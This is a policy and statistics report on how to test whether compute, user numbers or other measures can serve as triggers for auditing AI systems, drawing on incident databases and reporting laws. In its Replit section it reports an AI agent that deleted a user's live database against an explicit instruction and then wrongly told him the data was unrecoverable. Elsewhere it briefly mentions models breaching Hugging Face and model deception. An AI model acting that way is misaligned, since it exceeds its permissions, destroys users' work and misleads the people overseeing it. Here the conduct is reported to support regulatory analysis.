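The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects and classifies news stories about AI incidents. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* gives the monitor's peak as 435 incidents in January 2026 and its average as above 300 a month around that time. At that rate, the monitor records more incidents in two months than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. Most of the gap probably comes from the OECD's broader definition of an incident and its automatic collection.

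The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes reports from the AI Incident Database and rates each incident from 0 to 5 on ten types of harm, such as physical, financial and privacy harm. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) used a June 2026 version with 1,498 incidents. The ratings are useful, but because the tracker relies on the database for its reports, it can't serve as an independent check on what the database missed.

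### What companies must report

Laws now require some developers to report incidents to the authorities. Under California's SB 53, a frontier developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law defines these incidents narrowly. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model if someone dies or is injured. Like the Illinois law, it also covers deception by a model that raises catastrophic risk, except in a test designed to provoke it. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, so that breach would probably count only if it involved such deception.

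The EU's definition of a "serious incident" is wider. It includes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. Providers of models with systemic risk must report such incidents to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, have a separate duty to report to national market surveillance authorities.

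So far, outside researchers have received almost no usable information through these channels. The EU Act doesn't require the authorities to publish the reports. California's office must publish a yearly summary from January 2027, but the information will be anonymized and aggregated, and testing a trigger requires knowing which system caused each incident. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California still has to ensure the government itself receives enough information about serious incidents.

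California's reports wouldn't be a good test of its cutoff even if they were published in full, because they concern only models above the cutoff and can't show whether models below it do less harm. So a legislator who wants to test an audit trigger should require incident reports from many more developers than the trigger covers.

### Coding the Replit incident

A tester can learn a lot from public sources, as one well-documented case shows. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an AI agent from Replit, whose software lets people build apps by describing them. He had told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent told him he couldn't get the data back. According to Fortune (2025), he then recovered it himself.

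The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* names the parties, gives a date and links to five news reports. It has no fields for the underlying model, its compute, the number of users or the severity. A tester would have to find that information elsewhere.

| Field | Best available entry | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| System | Replit Agent | High |
| Underlying model | Claude Sonnet 4 | Fairly high |
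| Training compute | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | Low |
| Users of the agent | Unknown | None |
| Exposure | Unknown | None |
| Severity | Data recovered; about 100 hours of work lost | Moderate |

It is reasonable to infer that the model was Claude Sonnet 4. Replit (2025) announced in May that its agent ran on that model, and heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Lemkin was "apparently" using it.

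The compute figure is much less reliable. Anthropic treats the training compute of its Claude 4 models as proprietary, according to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, and Epoch AI labels its estimate speculative. If the estimate were too low by a factor of 2.2, the average error of Epoch AI's benchmark-based estimates, the true figure would be 1.1 × 10^26, which would put the model above the American cutoff instead of below it.

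Replit claimed millions of users and more than 500,000 business users that month, according to Neowin's *Vibecoding platform Replit now available on Microsoft Azure*. But those figures cover the whole platform, and many of those people may never have used the agent. Claude Sonnet 4 also had users outside Replit, so a test of models needs a different user count from a test of products. The most relevant measure of exposure would be the hours agents spent working with access to a live database, which only Replit could have counted.

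The severity rating a coder assigns depends on which source they read. The OECD's AI-written entry, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), describes "permanent data loss". Heise online reports that a backup existed, that the database belonged to a demo app and that Replit would compensate Lemkin. On a scale from 0 to 5, a coder might reasonably choose 3 after reading the OECD's entry and 1 after reading heise online's report. The estimate of 100 lost hours comes from Lemkin alone, so five news reports don't count as five independent sources.

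The tester also has to decide whether to attribute the incident to the model or to Replit. Claude Sonnet 4 issued the destructive command, but Replit had used the same database for testing and for live data, and its main remedy was to separate the two. A test of compute as an audit trigger would count the incident against the model, although a safer setup at Replit might have prevented the damage.

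### How press coverage distorts the record

Journalists prefer surprising or controversial stories, and a story about a famous product is easier to sell. Richards and colleagues found a large technology company among the developers or deployers in 35% of incidents. That could be proportionate, since those companies have many users, but nobody can tell without exposure data. Almost all the reports are in English, and very few of the incidents covered in the press reach the database. Seven incidents involve police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire, and Richards and colleagues suspect that this reflects the interests of a small team of editors who submitted many of the reports.

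Many harms never become news. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) points out that people hide unauthorized use at work or school, and that companies have little reason to publicize problems they find in testing. Databases built around single events also miss harms that accumulate, such as psychological dependence. The MIT tracker assigns only 42 of its 1,498 incidents to human-computer interaction, the category closest to this harm. The low number could mean that the harm is rare or that it seldom makes the news.

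Some incidents can't be linked to any system. In 9.4% of incidents in the AI Incident Database, neither the developer nor the deployer is known, and four-fifths of those cases involve deepfakes. If a tester drops these incidents, the remaining data will understate misuse. Companies seldom supply the missing information. Since editors began tagging official responses in 2023, only 5.8% of new incidents have received one, and most of the tagged reports turned out to be something else, such as reactions from victims or legislators.

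Counting news reports instead of incidents distorts the record further. The number of reports per incident ranges from 1 to 58 and depends partly on how long a volunteer kept looking. A security robot that fell into a fountain in 2017 has 29 reports, while the Replit deletion has 5. Counting incidents can also understate repeated failures, because the database can group later events with the same system, cause and harm under the first one as "variants". A system that fails in the same way 100 times may then appear as a single incident.

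Press attention can make an app's number of users seem to predict harm even when it doesn't. Suppose 10 famous apps have 100 million users each, 90 obscure apps have 1 million each, and every app causes 10 serious harms a year. The press reports half of the harms from famous apps and 2% of those from obscure ones.

| | Users per app | True harms per app | Recorded harms per app |
|---|---|---|---|
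| Famous apps | 100 million | 10 | 5 |
| Obscure apps | 1 million | 10 | 0.2 |

A user cutoff would do no better than choosing apps at random, but it seems to work very well because a famous app appears 25 times as harmful as an obscure one in the database. Dividing by users doesn't remove the error. The obscure apps are really 100 times as dangerous per user, but the recorded figures make them look only 4 times as dangerous. A compute cutoff can also look more predictive than it is, because many famous products run on the largest models.

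Growth in the yearly totals is just as hard to interpret. Recorded incidents rose by 55% in 2025. If use doubled that year and reporting stayed the same, the rate of incidents per use fell by about 22%. The rate fell further if journalists became more interested in AI and reported a larger share of incidents. Williams and Scurrell read the rise as a sign that companies are deploying AI faster than they can ensure its safety, and they may be right, but we can't tell from the totals alone.

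### Coding incidents consistently

Better coding can at least keep the tester from adding errors. Li and colleagues coded 499 generative AI incidents from the AI Incident Database and a similar collection called AIAAIC. They left out the OECD monitor because nobody reviews its entries by hand. Two coders practiced together on a random tenth of the incidents, coded the rest separately and then discussed every disagreement until they agreed.

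When the sources didn't show whether harm had occurred, the researchers assumed the worst case. For example, when a chatbot persuaded someone to euthanize a dog, they assumed that the decision was wrong. This is reasonable for a catalog of risks but unsuitable for testing a trigger, because it counts possible harms as actual ones. Unclear cases should have a separate code. Hiding the product's name and size from the coders would also help, because they might otherwise rate a famous company's failures as more serious.

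The rate of agreement between coders can be deceptive when serious incidents are rare. Suppose two coders each call 10 of 100 incidents serious, and they give the same answer on 90. By chance alone they would agree on about 82 (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82). Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, measures how far they got from chance toward perfect agreement:

**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

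Cohen's kappa here is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, which is mediocre. The coders agree on only 5 of the 15 incidents that at least one of them called serious.

Giudici and colleagues treat the MIT severity ratings as a ranking, because nothing shows that a 4 is twice as bad as a 2. An average of the ratings therefore has no clear meaning. A tester could decide in advance which rating counts as harmful and count the incidents at or above it. But a high threshold leaves few cases. For direct financial harm, 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents are rated 1 and only 10 are rated 5.

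### Estimating how many incidents are missing

The overlap between two databases can give a rough idea of what both have missed. Biologists use the same method to count fish. They mark some, release them and check what share of a later catch has marks. If database A has a incidents, database B has b, and m appear in both, then

**total number of incidents ≈ a × b / m**

Suppose database A contains 200 incidents, database B contains 150, and 60 are in both. A contains 60 of B's 150 incidents, or 40%. If A also contains 40% of all incidents, there are 500 incidents in total. The two databases together contain 290 different incidents, so about 210 are in neither.

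A tester can make the same estimate separately for famous and obscure products, which helps to correct for press attention.

| Products | In A | In B | In both | Estimated total | Share found by A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 150 | 60 | 45 | 200 | 75% |
| Obscure | 50 | 90 | 15 | 300 | 17% |

Judging by A alone, famous products cause three times as many incidents as obscure ones. After the correction, they cause fewer.

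The method assumes that an incident in one database is no more likely than any other to be in the second. AI databases violate this assumption because they draw on the same news, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. The MIT tracker is an extreme case. If all its incidents come from the AI Incident Database, m equals b, and the formula returns the number of incidents in that database, as if it had missed none.

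Missed matches have the opposite effect. The AI Incident Database dates the Replit deletion to July 18 and the OECD dates it to July 19, so a program that required identical dates would count it as two events. If a tester missed 20 of the 60 matches in the first example, the estimated total would rise from 500 to 750.

A source that doesn't depend on the press, such as court filings, insurance claims or reports companies send to regulators, would make a much better second list. Regulators could match their confidential reports to the public databases themselves and publish only the overlap for each group of products.

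## Testing whether a measure predicts harm

With a list of systems, each system's value on each measure, and a record of harms, a tester can check, mostly by counting, whether a trigger would have picked out the harmful systems. In an invented example, a regulator follows 200 AI apps for a year, and 20 of them cause serious harm. The regulator has enough auditors to examine 40 apps and wants to know whether to pick the 40 whose models took the most training compute or the 40 that people use most.

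### Fixing the test in advance

The tester should decide what counts as harm, and over what period, before seeing any results. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reduces this to four questions: who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event counts, and over what time. For the 200 apps, the tester might ask how many of those open to the public on January 1 contribute to a death or a hospital stay by December 31. An app that launches in March would be excluded, and an app that only costs people money would count as harmless. These choices are somewhat arbitrary, but a tester who makes them after seeing the results can easily favor one measure without meaning to.

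The tester also records each app's compute and use on January 1 and names the measures the test will compare. Someone who tries many measures afterwards will probably find one that seems to work. If 20 independent measures are all useless and each has a 5% chance of passing a statistical test by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

Each measure should then flag the same number of apps, ideally as many as the regulator can audit. Otherwise, a measure that flags only a few obvious cases can look much better than one that has to flag enough for a full year of inspections. *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (2019) describes a method called FINDER that appeared better on one success metric. But it had led to inspections of only 132 food establishments, while the city carried out 9,495 routine inspections in the same period.

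### Counting hits and misses

At the end of the year, the tester compares the two lists of 40 with the list of 20 harmful apps.

| Rule | Harmful apps flagged | Harmless apps flagged | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most compute | 8 | 32 | 8/20 = 40% | 8/40 = 20% |
| Most use | 14 | 26 | 14/20 = 70% | 14/40 = 35% |
| Random choice, on average | 4 | 36 | 4/20 = 20% | 4/40 = 10% |

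Sensitivity is the share of harmful apps that the trigger flags, and precision is the share of flagged apps that turn out harmful. Flagging apps at random would, on average, give a precision equal to the base rate, which is 10% here because 20 of the 200 apps are harmful. The ratio of a trigger's precision to the base rate measures its gain over random choice, and is 2 for compute and 3.5 for use.

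Sensitivity and precision mean little without the number of apps flagged. If a regulator flagged all 200 apps, sensitivity would be 100% and precision 10%.

The share of correct classifications is a bad summary of how well a trigger predicts harm. The use trigger classifies 168 of the 200 apps correctly (14 harmful and 154 harmless), or 84%. A rule that never flags anything classifies 180 correctly, or 90%, but misses all 20 harmful ones. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) advises against this statistic partly because it treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad.

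### Whether luck could explain the gap

Compute probably predicts harm to some extent. If the regulator had drawn 40 apps at random, it would have caught 8 or more of the harmful ones only about 2.5% of the time. For use, the chance of catching 14 or more at random is below one in a million. It's harder to tell whether use predicts harm better than compute does, because the two triggers caught many of the same apps.

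| | Use flagged it | Use missed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Compute flagged it** | 6 | 2 |
| **Compute missed it** | 8 | 4 |

The 6 harmful apps that both triggers caught and the 4 that both missed don't help to separate them. That leaves 10 apps on which they disagree, and use caught 8 of these. If the two measures were equally good, each of the 10 would be like a coin toss. McNemar's exact test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2, in either direction:

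**p = 2 × (1 + 10 + 45) / 2^10 = 0.11**

The numbers in the brackets count the ways compute could win 0, 1 or 2 of the 10 tosses. Equally good measures would produce a gap at least this large about 11% of the time, and researchers usually want a figure below 5% before they rule out luck. So 20 harmful apps are too few to establish even a difference between 40% and 70%. Both triggers flag 40 apps, so the same test also covers the difference in precision.

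Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, think the exact test is too cautious and recommend the mid-p test, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact test's p-value. Here that probability is 45/1,024, so p falls from 0.109 to 0.065, which is still too high to rule out luck by the usual standard of 0.05.

The test was likely to be inconclusive even if use is the better predictor in 80% of disagreements in the long run. With 10 disagreements, only a split of 9 to 1 or 10 to 0 gives a p-value below 0.05, and a split that favors use by that much would occur about 38% of the time. With 20 disagreements, which would take about 40 harmful apps, the chance of a clear result rises to about 80%.

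A p of 0.11 doesn't show that the two measures are equally good, either. A regulator who has to choose now should still choose use, unless it is much harder to measure, because on the evidence so far it is more likely to be the better predictor of harm.

### Comparing with simpler rules

A trigger should also beat rules that need no measurement, such as auditing everyone or no one. Van Calster and colleagues recommend this comparison for medical predictions, because good statistics alone don't show that a prediction leads to better decisions. A regulator can make it in dollars. With the cost of an audit (C), the loss from a harm (L) and the averted share (r) from the earlier cost rule,

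**net gain = hits × (r × L − C) − false alarms × C**

The table uses the harm of $500 million from the earlier cost example, of which an audit averts a fifth, or $100 million.

| Rule | Net gain if an audit costs $2 million | Net gain if an audit costs $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| 40 apps with the most compute | $720 million | $0 |
| 40 apps with the most use | $1,320 million | $600 million |
| All 200 apps | $1,600 million | −$2,000 million |
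| No apps | $0 | $0 |

When audits are cheap, auditing everyone would bring the largest gain if there were enough auditors. When an audit costs $20 million, the compute trigger breaks even, although it is twice as good as chance. The use trigger is worth having at either price.

Another simple rule is to audit the systems that caused harm last year. The US workplace-safety agency tends to prioritize inspections this way, according to The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), though the workplaces with the worst records aren't always the most dangerous today. If the apps that caused harm last year included 13 of this year's 20 harmful apps, counting users would add very little for the effort.

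### Dividing by exposure

The use trigger may have caught more harmful apps only because more people use them. Suppose each harmful app caused one serious harm and the 40 most-used apps accounted for 80% of all use that year. If every hour of use were equally risky in every app, we would expect 16 of the 20 harms (80%) to occur in those 40 apps, but only 14 did. Use therefore predicts total harm but not harm per use.

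The other 160 apps had 6 harms instead of the expected 4. If the popular apps had 80 million user-months and the others had 20 million, the rate was 14/80, or 0.175 harms per million user-months, in the popular apps and 6/20, or 0.30, in the others. The less popular apps may be a little more dangerous per user, but if both groups were equally dangerous, 14 or fewer of the 20 harms would still occur in the popular apps about a fifth of the time by chance.

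This doesn't count against the use trigger if the regulator wants to reduce total harm, but it would be unfair to tell the public that the flagged companies are careless.

Adjusting for exposure can also reverse a trend. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often US users turned to chatbots for support with suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and how often the chatbot encouraged these or failed to discourage them. Harmful conversations rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, but the total number of conversations seeking this support rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the harmful share fell from 60% to about a third. These figures are rough because Mengesha and colleagues had to apply OpenAI's data to every other chatbot. Accounting for uncertainty, they estimate a 59% chance that use grew while the harmful share fell.

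A count regression makes the same correction for many systems and several measures at once. In its simplest form, with one measure x, it is

**ln(expected harms) = ln(exposure) + a + b × x**

The term ln(exposure) is the offset. Its coefficient is fixed at 1, so the model assumes that harm doubles when use doubles. The main result is e^b, the factor by which harm per use changes when x rises by one.

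For example, let x be 1 for the 40 apps with the most compute and 0 for the rest, and suppose those 40 accounted for 25 million of the 100 million user-months. They had 8 harms, or 0.32 per million user-months. The other apps had 12 harms in 75 million user-months, or 0.16 per million. The regression gives e^b = 2, so the apps with the most compute had twice as many harms per user-month. This estimate suggests that compute helps predict harm even after accounting for use. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 4.9, so these apps could be slightly safer than the others or almost five times as dangerous.

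The standard version, Poisson regression, assumes that the variance of the counts equals their mean. Harms often come in clusters, which makes the variance larger. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, report variances 12 to 14 times the mean in their data on self-driving cars and deepfakes. For self-driving cars, the variance was only 1.2 times the mean when they counted incidents by the date they happened. They used negative binomial regression, which allows for the extra variance. If the 20 harms in the example were clustered, with a variance four times the mean, the interval for compute would widen to about 0.3 to 12.

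The result also depends on the quality of the exposure figure. Nobody counts how often people make deepfakes, so Abraham and colleagues used the number of stars that eight software projects had received on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Stars measure the tools' popularity more than their use. Even a precise figure can mislead if conditions differ. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, point out that developers of self-driving cars choose different test routes and environments, so their rates per mile aren't directly comparable. The same problem affects rates for AI apps with different purposes. A tester can add the type of app to the regression, but every variable added leaves fewer harms for each estimate.

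### Ranking curves

So far the regulator could audit exactly 40 apps. If that number may change, the tester can use a ROC curve to check how well a measure ranks all 200. The tester lowers the cutoff one app at a time and plots the sensitivity at each cutoff against the false alarm rate, the share of harmless apps that the trigger flags. At 40 audits, the use trigger has a sensitivity of 70% and a false alarm rate of 26/180, or 14%, compared with 40% and 18% for the compute trigger. A useless measure follows the diagonal, where both rates are equal.

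The area under the curve, or AUC, sums up the ranking in one number. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful app ranks above a randomly chosen harmless one:

**AUC = (pairs in which the harmful app ranks higher + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs**

An AUC of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. The example has 20 × 180, or 3,600, pairs. If the tester knows only whether the trigger flagged an app, ranking by use puts the harmful app higher in 14 × 154, or 2,156, pairs, and the two apps tie in 1,288. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of 2,800/3,600, or 0.78. The same calculation gives 0.61 for compute. Both figures would probably differ somewhat with the full rankings.

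The AUC is useful for comparing measures, but it covers cutoffs that no regulator would choose. A measure could have a high AUC because it sorts the bottom 100 apps well, which doesn't help a regulator who can audit only 40. The AUC also doesn't depend on the base rate. If there were 2,000 apps and still only 20 harmful ones, a trigger with the same sensitivity and false alarm rate would have the same AUC of 0.78 but a precision of about 5%. Van Calster and colleagues don't regard this as a flaw, since the AUC is meant to describe only ranking. They add that no AUC, however high, shows that a prediction is useful.

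### Later data and calibration

A measure may predict harm one year by luck, or stop predicting it when conditions change. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that every medical prediction model has an expiration date, usually unstated, because patients, treatments and record-keeping all change. AI apps surely change faster than patients do. The tester should therefore repeat the test on the next year's data, using the same trigger and the same definition of harm.

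Later data also allow a test of calibration, which is whether the predicted chances of harm match what happens. In the first year, 14 of the 40 most-used apps caused harm, or 35%, and so did 6 of the other 160, or 3.75%. If the regulator uses these shares as predictions for the second year, it expects 14 + 6, or 20, harmful apps. Suppose 30 apps cause harm and the use trigger catches 21 of them. Its sensitivity is still 70%, but the ratio of observed to expected harm is

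**O/E = 30/20 = 1.5**

A ratio above 1 means the predictions were too low, and a ratio below 1 means they were too high. The error matters if the regulator decides by comparing an app's chance of harm with the cost of an audit. With a 2% cutoff, the regulator would not audit an app with a predicted chance of 1.5%, although its real chance was probably about 2.25%.

A model can rank cases well and still be poorly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues examined a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumor is malignant. In patients recruited later than those used to build it, the model had an excellent AUC of 0.91, but there were 23% more cancers than it predicted.

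The total can also be right while the individual predictions are wrong. Suppose 20 apps cause harm in the second year, as expected, but only 10 of them are among the 40 most used. The popular apps then have a rate of 25% instead of 35%, and the others have 6.25% instead of 3.75%. The calibration slope β measures this kind of error. If p is the predicted chance and o the observed share,

**ln(o / (1 − o)) = α + β × ln(p / (1 − p))**

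The ideal slope is 1. Here it is 0.61, so the predictions were too extreme, being too high for the popular apps and too low for the rest. With more data, the tester could also divide the apps into five or ten groups and plot the observed share against the predicted share. But there are only 20 harms here, so ten groups would average two each and the plot would be mostly noise.

### Harm that auditors find because they look

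All of this assumes the tester knows which apps were harmful. Once a trigger is in force, auditors examine the flagged apps closely and mostly ignore the others, so they find more harm among the flagged ones. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the general problem, which is that the data for judging a decision system come from the same system someone wants to improve. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that medical researchers have long known it as verification bias, because doctors often order a definitive test only for patients who already look ill.

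Selective labels can make the worse trigger look better. Suppose the compute trigger was in force all year and harm came to light only when an auditor examined the app. The auditors examined all 40 apps with the most compute, plus 16 of the other 160. They found all 8 harmful apps in the first group. The second group had 12 harmful apps, and the auditors would find about one of them by examining a tenth of the group. Suppose the one they found is among the 8 that only the use trigger would have flagged.

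| | True sensitivity | Apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 8/20 = 40% | 8/9 = 89% |
| Use | 14/20 = 70% | 7/9 = 78% |

A regulator who trusted the second column would keep the compute trigger and reject the better one.

The standard correction is to divide the number of harmful apps found in each group by the share of the group that auditors examined. The one harmful app in the second group then counts as 1/0.1, or 10, and compute's corrected sensitivity is 8/(8 + 10), or 44%. That's close to the true figure, but partly by luck. If the auditors had found two harmful apps there, the estimate would be 29%. If they had found none, which would happen 27% of the time if they chose 16 apps at random, the estimate would be 100%, because zero divided by 0.1 is still zero.

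Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, found the same weakness in simulated cancer screening. When only a tenth of 5,000 patients had the definitive test, the corrected AUC was about as uncertain as one from a study of 100 fully tested patients. So the number of harmful systems found below the cutoff matters much more than the size of the dataset.

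The correction also requires that the examined apps be typical of their group. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) discusses what goes wrong when the people who choose cases know things that the data don't record. If the auditors had picked the 16 extra apps because of tips from employees, they might have found 4 harmful ones. The formula would scale these up to 40 and put compute's sensitivity at 17%, well below the true 40%. Tips help auditors find harm, but apps chosen this way are a poor basis for estimating how much there is. The US tax agency avoids this problem by fitting its main risk score only to randomly selected audits (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022, *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*).

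It's better to measure harm independently of the trigger, for example through reports that every developer has to file. News coverage is a poor substitute. Abraham and colleagues compared self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database with the collision reports that California requires. Over 85 months, the monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.12. When the robotaxi company Cruise suspended its operations in October 2023, its reported collisions fell to almost zero, but incidents in the database rose somewhat because journalists were writing about Cruise.

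A regulator can also audit every app eventually and use the measure only to set the order. Chicago inspects its restaurants this way, and *Hindsight Analysis* notes that this lowers the risk of a feedback loop, in which inspectors keep finding problems where they already look. But at 40 audits a year, a regulator would need five years to audit 200 apps, and many of them would have changed completely by then.

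### Audits that prevent the harm they predicted

Audits can also make a good trigger look like a poor predictor of harm. If an auditor finds a dangerous flaw and the developer fixes it, the app causes no harm and the record shows the trigger as a false alarm. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how a hospital model can similarly become a "victim of its own success". If the model predicts that a patient's blood pressure will collapse and doctors treat the patient in time, the prediction looks wrong.

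The size of the error depends on how well the audits work. In the next table, we assume that the use trigger is in force, that every harm is discovered, and that audits stop some share of the 14 flagged apps from causing harm.

| Share of harmful apps that audits fix | Flagged apps that still cause harm | Apparent precision | Apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14 | 35% | 70% |
| 9% | 12.7 | 32% | 68% |
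| 25% | 10.5 | 26% | 64% |
| 50% | 7 | 18% | 54% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Evidence from workplaces suggests that the middle rows are more realistic than the last. Johnson and colleagues found that inspections reduced serious injuries by 9% over five years. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health*, a meta-analysis, found a 25% lower risk of injury in inspected workplaces, though results varied widely between studies and the more recent ones suggest about 11%. If AI audits work about as well, the bias will be small compared with the uncertainty from having only 20 harms, but it would become serious if audits worked much better.

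The cleanest remedy is to test the trigger on data from before it took effect. But those data become outdated, and companies may change their behavior as soon as they expect a rule. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces this worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who thought that any authoritative economic forecast would change the events it predicted. An app company that expects an audit might fix its worst problems before the auditor arrives, or keep its user count just below the cutoff.

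A tester can instead correct the figures for the harm that audits prevent. If audits fix half of the harmful apps and 7 flagged apps still cause harm, then 7/(1 − 0.5), or 14, would have caused harm without audits. But the tester needs to know what share audits fix, and can't learn it by comparing audited apps with unaudited ones, because the audited apps were selected for being risky. Johnson and colleagues could measure the effect of inspections because the safety agency had assigned some at random.

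Counting the dangerous flaws that auditors find, as well as the harms that occur, would credit the trigger for prevented harm, but many flaws would never have hurt anyone. The user cutoff in the EU's Digital Services Act would look very precise by that count, since most of the audited services received negative opinions. Flaws are also found mainly in audited systems, so this method brings back the problem of selective labels.

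Auditors can raise a trigger's apparent precision by looking harder at flagged apps and, at the same time, lower it by getting problems fixed. If the apparent precision stays at 35% for years, the trigger may be working as well as ever, or its predictions may have become worse while the auditors became better at finding harm.

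## What such tests have found in AI and in other industries

As of December 2026, no published study appears to compare the training compute, user numbers or benchmark scores of individual AI systems with the harm those systems later caused. The closest AI research compares totals for the whole industry or sorts incidents by type and cause. Regulators of workplaces, restaurants and banks have used triggers for much longer, and researchers have tested several of them against real outcomes.

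### Use and incidents across the industry

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insurance for AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing whether use predicts harm. They wanted an AI equivalent of traffic deaths per mile driven, so they built one index of incidents and one of use, and set both to 1 in 2023. The incident index averages generative AI cases in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish on matters such as banned accounts. The use index averages user counts for ChatGPT and Gemini, ChatGPT messages, tokens processed and business spending.

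By 2025 the use index had reached 19.3 and the incident index 3.8, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80%. If that's right, a product with 50 million users caused about a fifth as much harm in 2025 as one of that size did in 2023. A user cutoff can therefore go out of date, much as a compute cutoff does.

The size of the fall is very uncertain. Trout and colleagues have only three yearly figures, and their incident index mixes actual harm with misuse that a company stopped. Depending on which data series is left out, the 2025 rate is between 11% and 31% of the 2023 rate. They also suspect that a growing share of AI failures goes unreported, which would exaggerate the improvement. Their only comparison within a single company shows a much smaller change. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's content moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the rate fell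 by about an eighth. But OpenAI may have become better at detecting abuse, which would hide some of the improvement.

Even perfectly accurate industry totals couldn't show whether a user cutoff picks out the right products, because total harm could rise with total use even if the most popular product were the safest. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), a simulation of the AI market, links incidents to the size of individual companies, but only because its designers assumed that incidents become more likely as market share grows.

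### What collections of incidents show

Incident collections leave out harmless systems, so they can't show how many false alarms a trigger would raise. They can still be used to check whether a measure counts the right thing.

The number of direct users may be a poor guide to how many people a generative AI system can hurt. Li and colleagues found that most of the 499 incidents they studied harmed people who hadn't interacted with the system. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which students at a Spanish school used an app to make fake nude images of classmates who had never used it. An audit trigger set at millions of users would probably miss an app like that.

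Jiao and colleagues classified 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children by main cause. They attributed 779 (59%) to the way companies and institutions deployed or governed the system, 297 (22%) to misuse, 196 (15%) to the model's own behavior and 59 (4%) to the handling of data. One incident they count as a deployment failure involved Snap's chatbot My AI, which discussed age-inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

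These results support auditing products instead of models alone, but they aren't evidence against using compute as a trigger, because the study didn't record compute and the badly deployed products may mostly run on the largest models. The coders also agreed only moderately about causes, so Jiao and colleagues treat these findings as provisional.

A regulator could also ask experts which risks matter most and then audit the systems most exposed to them. OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, publishes such a ranking for applications built on language models. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, by two leaders of that project (Lambros and Wilson, 2026), compared the experts' ranking with data on 6,639 incidents. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, was only 0.20 (90% interval −0.16 to 0.57), so the two rankings may agree no better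 than chance. Experts ranked prompt injection, in which an attacker's instructions hijack a model, first, but it came 12th in the incident data. They ranked misinformation 13th, but it came second in the data.

The experts may still be right. Companies work hard to block prompt injection, so few successful attacks become public, and new threats have hardly any record yet. Also, about 95% of the incidents come from databases of software vulnerabilities, which list flaws even if nobody has exploited them. For some types of risk, most of the labels that language models assigned were wrong. Because the comparison covers types of risk rather than individual systems, it can help a regulator decide what to test for, but it can't show whether the models that fail the test do more harm.

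Developers' own warnings would be an even weaker basis for a trigger. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined 461,181 model cards, the descriptions that developers publish with their models. Only 2,672 had a risk section that wasn't a copy of another card's. Developers also paid little attention to fraud and manipulation, although malicious use and misinformation made up the largest share of recorded incidents.

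Warnings to investors carry more legal weight, because US-listed companies can be liable for misleading ones. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the companies' filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In 45% of cases, the company had already disclosed that type of risk. A company that discloses many risks will get some matches by chance, so the researchers also shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents within each year.

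| Type of harm | Disclosed beforehand | Expected by luck |
|---|---|---|
| System failures, such as errors and security flaws | 62% | 54% |
| Harms to society, such as disinformation | 1% | 29% |

Companies' disclosures predicted system failures only slightly better than chance and almost never predicted harms to society. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies warn about harms that could cost them money. A trigger based on SEC filings would also miss most incidents, since about three-quarters of the 9,001 that the researchers collected involved no company registered with the SEC. OpenAI, which was not registered, had more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

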